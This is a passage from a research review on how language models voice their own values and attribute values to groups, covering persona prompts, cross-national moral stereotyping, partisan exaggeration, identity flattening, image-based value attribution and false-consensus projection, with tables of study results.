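| Foundation | Liberal label | Conservative label | Liberal biographies | Conservative biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.17 |
| Fairness | −0.20 | −0.34 | −0.36 | −0.68 |
| Loyalty | −0.76 | +0.13 | −1.11 | +0.47 |
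| Authority | −1.59 | −0.04 | −1.84 | +0.90 |
| Purity | −1.67 | −0.16 | −1.85 | +0.73 |

The liberal label moved answers on authority and purity by more than 1.5 points, while the conservative label hardly moved them. The conservative answers differed significantly from the unlabeled ones only on fairness. Taken at face value, these results mean that the models answer as conservatives by default.

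It is at least as likely that the models just tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In their plain answers, they agreed more strongly than both human groups with the statements for all five foundations. Liberals tend to reject statements about authority and purity, so a model that agrees with every statement will look conservative whatever its politics. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues raise this tendency to agree as a possibility and say that further experiments would have to test it. One way would be to use statements worded in the opposite direction.

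The biographies had a different effect from the label. Being told about the hardware store owner and others like him raised the models' agreement on authority by 0.90, where the word "conservative" had lowered it by 0.04. Part of the reason may be that the label prompt also told the models not to emphasise the ideology. Either way, the size of the gap for "conservatives" depends heavily on how a researcher describes one. (Both sets of conservative answers also overshot those of real conservatives on every foundation, while the liberal label brought the models within 0.3 points of real liberals.)

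The four models varied, and pooling them hides how. The human answers are also old, as they come from a 2009 study.

### The shift that every persona shares

A model's general habit of agreeing matters less if researchers measure its priorities instead of its raw agreement. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 520 short replies to questions from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column. The researchers asked 681 people how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply, and gave the same people a questionnaire on the ten Schwartz values. A reply counted as a measure of benevolence, for example, if people's ratings of it correlated with their benevolence scores at 0.3 or more. Models then rated the replies in the same way. The researchers subtracted each model's average rating, so a positive score for a value means that the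 model rated the replies linked to that value higher than it rated replies in general.

Most of the 44 models tested put benevolence, security and self-direction near the top, and power, achievement and tradition near the bottom. Only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was also tested answering as a member of different groups. The persona prompts were as short as "Your gender is male." The table shows how some of these prompts changed its scores from those it gave without a persona.

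| Persona | Benevolence | Universalism | Conformity | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | −0.37 | −0.25 | +0.33 | +0.36 |
| Female | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Left-wing | −0.53 | −0.19 | +0.41 | +0.43 |
| Centrist | −0.55 | −0.43 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Right-wing | −0.35 | −0.63 | +0.63 | +0.33 |

Men and women together make up nearly everybody, so if GPT-4o's plain answers described people in general, the changes for men and for women should roughly cancel out. Instead, the weight it gave to benevolence fell by a large and almost identical amount for both, so gender doesn't explain the drop. The same drop appeared with personas of every age group, education level and political leaning, which means GPT-4o gave less weight to benevolence whenever it answered as a particular kind of person.

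A gap between voiced and attributed values may not reflect a belief about a particular group, because much of it can be shared across groups. A researcher who tested GPT-4o with only the male persona would find a gap of 0.37 on benevolence and might read it as a belief that men are unkind. Subtracting one persona's result from another's removes the shared part and leaves a difference of 0.01 between men and women.

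The differences that remain after subtraction can still be large. The male persona scored 0.58 higher than the female one on tradition, while in answers from 37,498 people in the European Social Survey, women scored 0.11 higher than men. The left-wing persona scored 0.74 higher than the right-wing one on hedonism, compared with 0.03 among real respondents.

It isn't clear why the shared drop occurs. GPT-4o may treat people as less benevolent than the Assistant character, which would be reasonable because developers trained that character to be helpful. Or adopting a persona may just lower the model's high priorities and raise its low ones. The changes for men fit that explanation, but the female persona lowered tradition, which was already at the bottom. Han and colleagues express each human group's score in the European data relative to the average person, so the scores show how groups differ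 from one another but not whether the average person is less benevolent than GPT-4o.

### Chinese models and a Chinese persona

Giving a model a persona may also change its answers very little. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. The items were the 36 from the newer Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment can be justified. Each model answered every item 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, with no assigned nationality, as a Chinese person and as an American.

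The researchers standardised each person's and each model's ratings, which removes any general tendency to give high ones. They then measured how closely each model's pattern of answers matched each person's, on a scale that works like a correlation. The human answers came from about 500 people in each country for the moral questionnaire, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents for the survey.

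All 20 models were more similar to the American respondents than to the Chinese ones, with a gap of about 0.30 on the survey items and 0.175 on the moral questionnaire. Giving a model a persona of the same nationality as the respondents, instead of the other nationality, raised its similarity to them by only 0.038 and 0.014. Switching from an American persona to a Chinese one changes the gap by twice those amounts, because it moves the model closer to Chinese respondents and further from Americans. That change is only about a quarter of the gap on the survey and a sixth on the questionnaire. Matching the language had a similarly small effect (0.042 and 0.017), and matching the company's country had a smaller one (0.008 and 0.004).

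Some of the American advantage comes from the participants' answers rather than the models'. On the moral questionnaire, even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants, presumably because the Chinese participants varied more. Haslett and colleagues found that the advantage was substantially larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average, so the participants' answers don't fully explain it.

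Much of the remaining difference came from a few topics. Models and Americans gave their highest moral ratings to caring for others, which Chinese participants rated about average. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, and corporal punishment as less justifiable, than Chinese respondents did.

These results seem to clash with those of Wedgwood and colleagues, who found China among the countries where forecasting helped most. The studies differ in their questions and their measures, but they also differ in what they asked for. Haslett and colleagues told models "You are from China" and never asked them to predict what a Chinese person would say. A weak persona effect is compatible with the models knowing quite a lot about Chinese opinion. (Nationality did make some models more willing to answer: five refused certain survey items every time without one,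 and only three had to be left out once the personas were included.)

### Changing the person without naming a group

A forecasting prompt changes two things at once, because it names a group and it asks about somebody other than the model. If P is the answer the model attributes to an unspecified person, the gap splits into two parts:

A − S = (P − S) + (A − P)

The first bracket is the effect of asking about someone else, and the second is the effect of naming the group. Measuring P would take one extra prompt, such as "How do you think someone would answer?" Wedgwood and colleagues did not include such a prompt, so the contribution of each effect to GPT-5.4's shift of 0.261 is unknown.

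In their data, when the country stayed the same and the model went from playing a person to predicting one, the shift grew by 0.068 for GPT-5.4, 0.039 for Qwen, 0.022 for Gemini and 0.017 for Claude. Going from the language-only prompt to the persona added 0.056 for GPT-5.4 and almost 0.09 for each of the others. For GPT-5.4, switching from playing to predicting therefore mattered at least as much as the country did.

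Research on emotions points the same way. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), eight models rated 270 everyday scenes, each linked to one of 15 emotions, on 17 qualities such as pleasantness and effort. The main version was in the first person and asked the model to imagine it had recently been in the situation. In the third person, the models consistently rated the same unpleasant scenes as less unpleasant and less effortful. Their ratings also became more uniform within each emotion and more distinct between emotions. Nationality personas, by contrast, left this structure essentially unchanged.

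A change of grammatical person can therefore alter a model's answers systematically, even when no nation or party is mentioned. The experiment is only indirect evidence about values, because it measured how models arrange emotions. A nationality persona could change a model's opinions on divorce without changing that arrangement. The human participants answered only in the first person, so it is also unknown whether people would show the same effect, though they may well, because people find others' troubles easier to bear than their own.

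In *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason why the third person helps. They wrote descriptions of characters who face 345 high-stakes dilemmas, such as which patient should get a kidney, and asked models whether each character would find a given action acceptable. Models were significantly less accurate when the question was in the first person than when it was about "Character A".

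Lee and colleagues also measured how easily a description could steer a model from its own preference. Suppose 0 means always choosing safety, 1 means always choosing self-esteem, and a model scores 0.6 without a character description. If describing a safety-minded character lowers the score to 0.15, the score has moved 0.45 out of a possible 0.6, so the model's steerability towards safety is 0.75. For most pairs of values, models were easier to steer in the third person, but steering towards safety over self-esteem worked better in the first person. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because developers stress safety in training, so the first person suits a preference the model already has.

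If that is right, then speaking as "I" lets more of the model's own preferences into the answer, and a persona prompt will understate what the model would attribute to the group. That would explain why forecasting moved answers further than personas did in all four models Wedgwood and colleagues tested. But the characters in *CLASH* came with their values written out, so the models only had to read and apply them, whereas predicting an Egyptian's answer takes knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply.

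The missing control is complicated because a model may assume that "someone" comes from a particular place. When JEV answered in Arabic for an undescribed person, its responses fell about halfway between its American and Saudi answers, so the language apparently partly implied a nationality. Researchers would therefore have to measure P separately in every language they use, and P would still reflect the model's default assumptions about who the person is.

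## Are the values attributed to groups accurate or stereotyped?

An attributed answer can be wrong in several ways, and a single error score may not distinguish them. Suppose older residents of a town rate the importance of tradition at 4 out of 5 on average and younger residents rate it at 3, with some people in each group choosing each option. A model that attributes a 3 to the older residents and a 2 to the younger ones gets both averages wrong but the difference right. A model that answers 4.5 and 2.5 exaggerates the difference. A model that attributes exactly 4 to every older resident gets the average right but shows too little variety. A model could even get all the numbers right and still give an outsider's view of the group when a researcher asks it to write as an older resident, for example by inventing a character who has sore knees and complains about phones.

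Researchers use the word "stereotype" for four kinds of error, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. A group's survey average is enough to show that a model has the average wrong. Showing that a model exaggerates the difference between two groups requires surveys of both. Showing that it understates the variety within a group requires the full spread of that group's answers, and showing that it gives an outsider's view requires members' own words.

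### The average person in 48 countries

For *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari asked models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the newer Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They compared the models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people, according to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026).

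According to *The immorality of too much money*, people rate each of the questionnaire's 36 statements from 1 to 5. Several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, answered each question ten times and produced 103,680 estimates, enough to cover every statement and country 60 times. Llama models and Gemini Pro took similar tests. These models are all old now, so the results may not hold for current ones.

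The models overestimated how strongly people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia hold moral values overall, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They overestimated how much people in Western countries value care and authority, and underestimated how much people in most countries, especially less Westernised ones, value equality and purity.

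The researchers compared countries by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared errors on the six values. A model that is half a point off on every value gets a distance of 1.22, whether its estimates are too high or too low. The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Atari told Dolan that models may do better on countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden.

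To test whether English prompts had caused the pattern, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in those languages too. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. They also did so on a questionnaire from a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which treats morality as seven strategies for cooperating, such as family values, reciprocity and bravery. That comparison covered 63 countries and 29 languages.

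The second theory matters because psychologists doubt that moral foundations questionnaires measure the same thing everywhere. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of the research, reports that researchers did not find the original questionnaire's five-part structure in a study of 27 countries. The newer version did better in a study of 19 countries.

Neither check accounts for the possibility that people in different countries use rating scales differently. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as one reason for rescaling World Values Survey answers before comparing countries, since people in some cultures may avoid extreme ratings. If Nigerians are readier than Canadians to say that a statement describes them extremely well, a model that doesn't account for this will underestimate Nigerians' answers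 even if it is right about their values. But its task was to predict the survey answers, so the underestimate is still an error.

The main survey was also online, so its respondents may be better educated and more in touch with the rest of the world than their compatriots. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's age and sex distribution, but this doesn't correct for education. A model that described the average Moroccan perfectly could therefore seem inaccurate when compared with the Moroccan survey answers.

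*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of the work, says that models stereotype non-Western populations. Such stereotyping need not exaggerate how different those populations are. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) summarises a study of 25 populations in which people outside rich Western countries endorsed purity more. A model that underestimates purity most in those countries therefore makes countries look more alike than they are. For example, if the true averages are 2.5 in one country and 3.5 in another, and a model estimates 2.4 and 2.9, both estimates are too low and the estimated difference is 0.5 instead of 1. Eriksson and colleagues likewise found that models understate how much societies differ over everyday norms.

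The comparison measures attribution error, which is how far the models' estimates are from the survey results. It doesn't include the models' own answers, so it can't show how far the estimates are from those.

*GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024) suggests how a model can get many averages wrong at once. GPT-4 estimated public opinion on moral issues in 63 countries covered by the World Values Survey. In the survey data, countries differ along two main dimensions, one for personal and sexual matters and the other for violence and dishonesty. GPT-4's estimates varied almost entirely along one dimension, and they correlated nearly perfectly with its estimates of how liberal or conservative each country is.

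GPT-4's answers looked as if they were all derived from a single estimate of how liberal each country is. Such an estimate helps predict views on divorce, but it works poorly for a country where people accept divorce and condemn bribery. GPT-4 was also more accurate for high-income countries than for low-income ones, even when the researchers separated issues like divorce from issues like bribery.

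Atari attributes such patterns both to the text models learn from and to the way developers turn them into chatbots. The text alone may be enough to produce them, since *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) found the same advantage for rich Western countries in earlier, pre-trained English-language models.

### Republicans and Democrats

With political parties, models tend to err the other way and overstate the difference. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested an explanation from psychology. People often judge a group by what sets it apart from others rather than by what is common within it. Psychologists call this the representativeness heuristic, and they measure how representative a trait is by dividing its frequency in the group by its frequency elsewhere. About 10% of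 people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with under 2% worldwide, so the ratio is above 5. Red hair therefore seems typical of the Irish, even though most don't have it.

Jeoung and colleagues took ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. One asks about health insurance on a scale from 1 (a government plan) to 7 (private insurance). Respondents first place themselves on the scale, then the Democratic and Republican parties. The researchers had six models answer the questions about the parties. They compared the models' guesses with people's guesses, and both with the positions voters chose for themselves.

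They measured exaggeration with a number called γ (gamma). If R and D are the average positions that Republican and Democratic voters gave for themselves, then:

predicted Republican position = R + γ(R − D)

An accurate prediction has a γ of 0. A positive γ means the prediction places Republicans farther from Democrats than they actually are, and a small negative γ means it places them closer. Adding 1 to γ gives the ratio defined earlier for the voiced-attributed gap, with the Democrats' actual position in place of the model's own answer.

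The table gives each model's average γ. The last column shows where that model would place Republicans on a hypothetical question whose true averages are 4.5 for Republicans and 3.5 for Democrats.

| Who is guessing | γ, political questions | γ, moral foundations | Predicted Republican position (true value 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 0.44 | not measured | 4.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 | 5.09 |
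| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 | 5.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 | 5.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 5.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 | 6.16 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 | 6.16 |

Every model exaggerated more than people did on the political questions. The ranking is uncertain because γ varied widely between questions. Its standard deviation was 1.16 for people and 2.19 for Llama 3 8B, so with only ten questions the difference between 0.44 and 0.59 could easily be chance. Some of the variation probably comes from questions on which the parties hardly differ, where γ, like the earlier ratio, is unstable.

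The wording is a bigger problem. Voters gave their own positions, while the people and models guessing gave the *party's* position, and a party's platform can be more extreme than its voters. A model that placed the Democratic Party correctly would then appear to exaggerate. People answered the same question, so the wording alone doesn't explain why models exaggerated more. But people who don't know a party's position may choose the middle of the scale, which would make the average human guess more moderate. A model trained on a lot of text about party platforms would be less likely to do this. Asking about the average Republican or Democratic *voter* would separate knowledge of the party from exaggeration about its supporters.

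Exaggeration was generally smaller on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, where the models' guesses were compared with the answers of 919 people. For Republicans, it was concentrated in loyalty and authority, with little distortion on harm and purity. No people made guesses in this part of the study, so it can't show whether models exaggerate moral differences more than humans do.

People can sometimes correct a judgement once they know what distorted it, so Jeoung and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. They explained the heuristic to the model before asking, asked it to give reasons, or showed it its first answer with the explanation and asked it to revise. They tracked the effect with a second measure, κ (kappa), which takes the option most distinctive of Republicans in the model's predictions and divides its representativeness by the share of real Republicans who chose it.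 Suppose a model predicts option 7 for 60% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats, which gives a representativeness of 30. If 20% of real Republicans chose 7, κ is 150.

On the political questions, real voters' answers gave a κ of about 18. The new prompts lowered GPT-4's κ from 115 to between 25 and 33, and GPT-3.5's from 69 to between 19 and 41. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 started at about 11, below the voters' figure. The prompts changed Qwen2.5's κ little, and explaining the heuristic raised Llama's to 17.

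These reductions don't show that the models' averages became more accurate. Because κ depends on a ratio, it rises sharply when a model almost never gives Democrats a certain answer, and it can fall sharply if the model's answers merely become more varied. κ can also diverge widely from γ. Qwen2.5 had the largest γ of any model on the moral questionnaire, but its κ there was 19.5, below the 23.3 for real respondents. The prompts probably made GPT-4's portrayal of the two parties more varied, which is an improvement whether or not the averages moved.

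### Members' own words and outsiders' imitations

A multiple-choice answer can't reveal whose view of a group a model has learned. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared free-text answers instead. For each of 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability, they collected 100 responses per question from members and 100 from outsiders imitating a member, such as White people answering as a Black person. The study had 3,200 participants. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models also gave 100 responses each when told to "speak from the perspective of" a member living in America.

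One question was "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?", with the identity changed for each group. Others were about political topics such as immigration and healthcare. Before comparing the responses, the researchers removed words that named the identity. They then used software that turns each response into a list of numbers, so that responses with similar meanings have similar lists. For every model response, they found the most similar response by a group member and the most similar one by an outsider, and tested which was closer on average. They also used five other measures, based on shared words, overall similarity and ratings on a five-point scale.

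The question about life in a group produced 24 comparisons for each identity, from six measures and four models. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions produced 48 comparisons for each identity. The models were closer to the outsiders in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The pattern disappeared when the task was to say whether a message was offensive or to rewrite something more positively. All six measures come from the same texts, so the counts overstate the independent evidence.

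Writing about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 began one response by explaining that it could not fully see "the images of crowds at the border". A blind person has little reason to mention this when discussing immigration, but a sighted outsider imagining blindness may think of it first.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training text, which rarely records who wrote it. When a text mentions "a non-binary person" or "a White person", the author may well not belong to that group. White Americans, for instance, seldom comment on being White, so much of the text that mentions Whiteness comes from other people. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced labels with names, because authors' names do appear alongside their writing. With a name like Darnell Pierre in place of "Black man", the models' answers moved closer to what Black participants wrote, except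 in Llama 2's answers for Black men. Names made less difference for White men and women, even though outsiders' descriptions should have been a problem for them too.

The models may resemble the outsiders partly because of the task. Both were asked to portray an identity, while members were only asked for their opinion. Anyone asked to sound blind will mention blindness, whatever they have read, and removing the word "blind" still leaves remarks about not seeing the border. Asking members to make their identity clear in their answers would control for this. If the models still resembled the outsiders more than the members, the training text would be the likelier cause.

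Wang and colleagues also measured *flattening*, the loss of variety within a group, in four ways: how many of the words and word pairs in a response were rare among the other responses, how far apart in meaning two responses were on average, how widely the whole set of responses was spread, and how many of five answer categories the set covered. On nearly every measure, for every model and group, the models' responses were less varied than people's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five categories in 100 attempts.

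When asked about non-binary life, models repeatedly described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, as if all non-binary people used "they". One participant wrote instead, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns." Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, did not solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 used as many rare words as people did, but only because it had started to produce nonsense.

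Wang and colleagues' explanation for flattening, that the training objective rewards likely text, is only partly convincing. In pre-training, a model scores best when its probabilities match the real frequencies. If 30% of the relevant texts express a view, the best prediction gives that view a 30% probability, and random sampling should then reproduce the variety. All four models had also been trained further to follow instructions, which Wang and colleagues suggest is why the two GPT models were especially flat. Narrow variety is also a problem when researchers use models to replace whole samples of respondents.

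### Values read from a photograph

Howard, Su and Fraser tested six open-weight models that accept images as well as text. They showed the models photographs of the same person in different settings, such as a church or a mosque, different countries, or homes at three income levels. They asked questions like "Based on the depicted socioeconomic context, what moral values does this person hold?" and told the models to reply with a list. GPT-5.4 then assigned each listed value to a moral foundation.

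Each foundation's score was its share of the list. Howard and colleagues ranked the settings by this score and compared the ranking with the one in human surveys, using a correlation that is 1 when the two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other. For income, they used World Values Survey respondents in the bottom, middle and top income groups. They limited the comparison to loyalty, authority and purity because their method of extracting foundation scores from that survey agreed with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire only for those three.

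The models did fairly well on loyalty and purity. Two put the income groups in the same order as the survey on loyalty every time, and three had a correlation of 0.83 on purity. But all six got the order wrong on authority, with correlations from −0.33 to −0.83. In the survey, people on lower incomes endorse authority more, for example through more confidence in the army and police or more support for a strong leader. The models, however, listed more values such as deference, order and hierarchy for people in richer homes.

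Because there are only three income levels, swapping two of them greatly changes the correlation. In a resampling test, only LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen3.6-27B had a range of plausible values entirely below zero. The agreement between models is stronger evidence than any one correlation, though all six saw the same photographs. Four models also gave usable answers when they received a description of the setting instead of a photograph. Their average correlation weakened from −0.54 to −0.18, and Molmo-7B's became positive. The photographs therefore seem to strengthen an association that most of the models have already learned from text.

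The scoring may also contribute to the inversion. Values are scored as shares of a list, so a model that names many family and religious values for a poor household will have a lower share for authority, even if it mentions authority just as often. Survey respondents face no such trade-off, since they can agree strongly with everything. The labels matter less, because the inversion remained in all six models when a panel of three other models sorted the values.

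The survey also records what people say about themselves, whereas the models were describing someone else. To test whether this difference explained the inversion, Howard and colleagues used a first-person prompt, "Imagine you are the person in this image", followed by the same kind of question. On matched images, the inversion persisted in five of the six models. The exception was Gemma 3, which went from −0.50 to 0.33, while LLaVA's inversion strengthened from −0.17 to −0.67. The first-person prompt also cut InternVL3-8B's refusals on nationality from 27% to 2%.

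This makes it unlikely that grammatical person alone explains the inversion. The answers still aren't values the model voices as its own, since "imagine you are the person in this image" is a persona prompt. To find out whether people would make the same mistake about class and authority, researchers would need to have them guess from the same photographs.

The researchers found another problem when they split the results by the apparent race of the person in the picture. They calculated how often each model put two income levels in the same order as the survey, where random guessing would score 0.50. For Middle Eastern people, four of the six models scored well below that, with Qwen3.6 at 0.11 and Gemma 3 at 0.19. Gemma 3 scored 0.85 for Black people. Scores as low as 0.11 mean that a model mostly reversed the survey's order. Howard and colleagues suggest that these models attribute faith,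 family and deference to Middle Eastern people whatever their income, which would be a clear case of too little variety. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that ignored income would score near 0.50.

### When an attributed difference is a mistake

A common reply to this research is that stereotypes can contain true information. Jeoung and colleagues accept this and call it the *kernel of truth*. Most of the models they tested put the parties in the correct order but exaggerated the distance between them. Qwen3.6's ordering of five countries on the three moral foundations had an average correlation of 0.73 with the surveys. A model that attributed no differences to groups would lose this accurate information.

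An estimate can get the direction of a difference right and still be less accurate than one that ignores the difference. On the imaginary question where Republicans average 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, guessing the midpoint, 4, for both parties would be wrong by 0.5 for each. A guess with a γ of 0.89, like GPT-4's, is wrong by 0.89. In general, exaggerating the difference is worse than ignoring it once γ exceeds 0.5. By that standard, all six models did worse on the political questions than guessing the midpoint for both parties would have. Their answers would still be useful for telling which party was further to the right.

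A difference that a model attributes to groups counts as an error if it departs from the difference their members report on the same question by more than sampling error and different uses of the scale could explain. A model's placement of a party therefore shouldn't be judged by the opinions of the party's voters, which are a separate question. An attributed difference can be accurate even if it is large, unflattering, or at odds with the answer the model gives as its own. Missing a real difference is also an error. If Egyptians report more disapproval of divorce than Swedes do, a model that attributes equal disapproval to both is wrong.

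An outsider's view needs a separate test because there is no average to compare it with. A sighted person may describe blindness accurately, but it is a mistake to present that description as what a blind person would say, because what a person chooses to mention is part of their answer.

A correct average can also mislead when the question is about one person. Suppose the answers of Republicans and Democrats on the imaginary question follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.5. A randomly chosen Democrat will then be further to the right than a randomly chosen Republican nearly a third of the time. Howard and colleagues also distinguish between groups and individuals, and say that refusing may be the better response when a user asks about the values of an individual in a photograph. Gemma 4 31B, which they tested separately, refused more than 90% of the time. One of the lists it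 did give, for someone pictured in a Moroccan setting, began with hospitality, loyalty and honour.

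## Does a model's own answer colour what it attributes to others?

Some errors in attributed answers may come from the model's own answer rather than from what it has learned about the group. People make this kind of error too. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man has filmed the reader praising a supermarket and asks permission to use the film in a television commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would sign the release, then said whether they would sign it themselves. Those who would sign estimated 75.6%, while those who would refuse estimated 57.3%. This 18.3-point difference is an example of the *false consensus effect*, in which people who choose an option think it is more common than people who reject it do.

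The effect is relative, so people can show it without believing that most others agree with them. A man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few others would, but he probably thinks it less strange than other people do. Ross and colleagues found the effect in all four stories, and in 32 of 34 questions about students' own traits, habits and expectations. It also appeared when they gave 80 students a real choice about whether to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. Those who agreed thought 62.2% of others would agree too, while those who refused thought 33.0% would.

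### Why some projection is reasonable

Two people can both reason well and still disagree about how common an opinion is, though they can't both be right. Each person's own opinion is a sample of one from the public. Similarly, someone who draws a blue chip from an urn of unknown contents should expect more blue chips in it than someone who draws a red one should.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, take this argument from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. If every mix of chips is equally likely at the start and k of n draws are blue, the best estimate of the blue share is (k + 1)/(n + 2). That is a half before any draw, two thirds after one blue chip and one third after one red chip. Two people who gave opposite answers and know only their own should therefore make estimates 33 points apart, almost twice the average gap of 17 in Ross's four stories.

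The justified difference shrinks as people learn about others, because changing one answer out of n moves the estimate by only 1/(n + 2). Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board experiment to students and asked them to suppose that 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed to wear the board. A student's own answer should then have changed the estimate by less than 5 points, but students who would have worn the board gave estimates 14.9 points higher than those who would not.

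To separate reasonable projection from the excess, Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and what percentage of people would agree. They then calculated correlations across the 40 statements for each student:

- Students' own answers correlated with their estimates at 0.35 on average, which shows that they projected.
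- Their own answers correlated with the true percentages at 0.18. Most people hold more majority opinions than minority ones, so some projection was justified.
- Their own answers also correlated at 0.16 with their errors, meaning the estimate minus the true percentage. Someone who gave their own answer only the weight it deserved would make errors unrelated to it, so this correlation measures the excess.

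Suppose 70% of filmgoers like each of actors A and B, 30% like each of C and D, and one filmgoer likes A, B and C but not D. She can't tell that her liking for C is unusual, so she reasonably guesses that A, B and C are all more popular than D. If she guesses 80% for those three and 20% for D, her errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10, which correlate with her tastes at 0.66. If she instead guesses 60% for those three and 40% for D, the correlation is −0.17. Both sets of guesses rank the actors identically, but only the first gives her own taste too much weight.

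Warning students about the bias did not remove it, and neither did showing them the correct figure after each estimate. Projection also made their estimates slightly more accurate. The estimates correlated with the true percentages at only 0.07, and this correlation fell to 0.01 once the researchers controlled for the students' own answers.

The case for projecting is much weaker for a language model, which belongs to none of the groups it describes and whose training text contains the opinions of far more than 20 people. It should give its own answer very little weight unless it knows almost nothing about the group. (People may not project onto everyone either. Krueger and Clement cite an earlier experiment that found excess projection onto the general population and people's own gender, but not onto out-groups.)

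### When researchers choose the model's answer

In an early test on models, Choi, Hong and Kim (*People will agree what I think*, 2024) gave Ross's four stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model played 40 undergraduates, half Korean and half European American, with equal numbers of men and women. After each story, the researchers inserted a reply that named one of the two options, as if the model had written it. They then asked the model what percentage of "your peers" would choose each.

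The table shows how many points higher the estimate for an option was when that option was the supposed choice.

| Story | Students in 1977 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual or group term paper | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Supermarket commercial | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Paying or contesting a traffic ticket | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
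| Vote on the space programme | 8.9 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

(For the last story, Choi and colleagues give the human figure as 17.2, which is Ross's average over all four stories.)

Each model showed a statistically significant effect in three stories, but the sizes follow no clear pattern. Mixtral's effect was twice the human one in the supermarket story and almost zero in the term paper story. The significance tests also treat the 40 characters as separate participants, although they could give nearly identical answers. In the space story, for example, GPT-4 gave 60% to whichever option it had supposedly chosen, for every character. But Claude 3's effect in that story was 17.2 points for American characters and 1.0 for Korean ones, so the character could also matter a great deal.

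Choi and colleagues assigned the choices because the models' free choices hardly varied. GPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA 2 chose the individual paper for all 40 characters, which left no characters who chose the group paper for comparison. The experiment therefore did not measure projection from the models' own preferences. Claude 3's estimate followed the text in the conversation, even though it never chose the group paper freely. When the inserted reply had it choosing that paper, it estimated that 60% of its peers would do the same.

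In a second experiment, the researchers followed the inserted choice with a short first-person argument for the opposite option. A character who had just agreed to sign the release might continue, "I would not sign the release because I value my privacy". Claude 3's effect in the supermarket story went from 25.5 to −29.5, and Mixtral's from 40.5 to −33.0. Both models now attributed to their peers the preference expressed most recently in the conversation.

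Only four combinations of model and story produced enough free choices of both kinds for a comparison. The effect appeared in two, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 on the space programme, and was absent for Mixtral on the term paper and Claude 3 on the traffic ticket. Choi and colleagues conclude that free choices give much the same result as assigned ones, which is a generous reading of two cases out of four, both from the same story. That story is also confusing, because it describes a plan to spend more on space but asks for a vote for or against a "cutback". The free choices were also those of invented students rather than the models' own.

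Other research suggests that a model's apparent self can be equally easy to reassign. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models associated positive words with their own names and companies, but when researchers gave a model a false identity, it preferred that identity instead. Models that seem to favour themselves may therefore be favouring whatever identity the prompt assigns them.

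### Later studies

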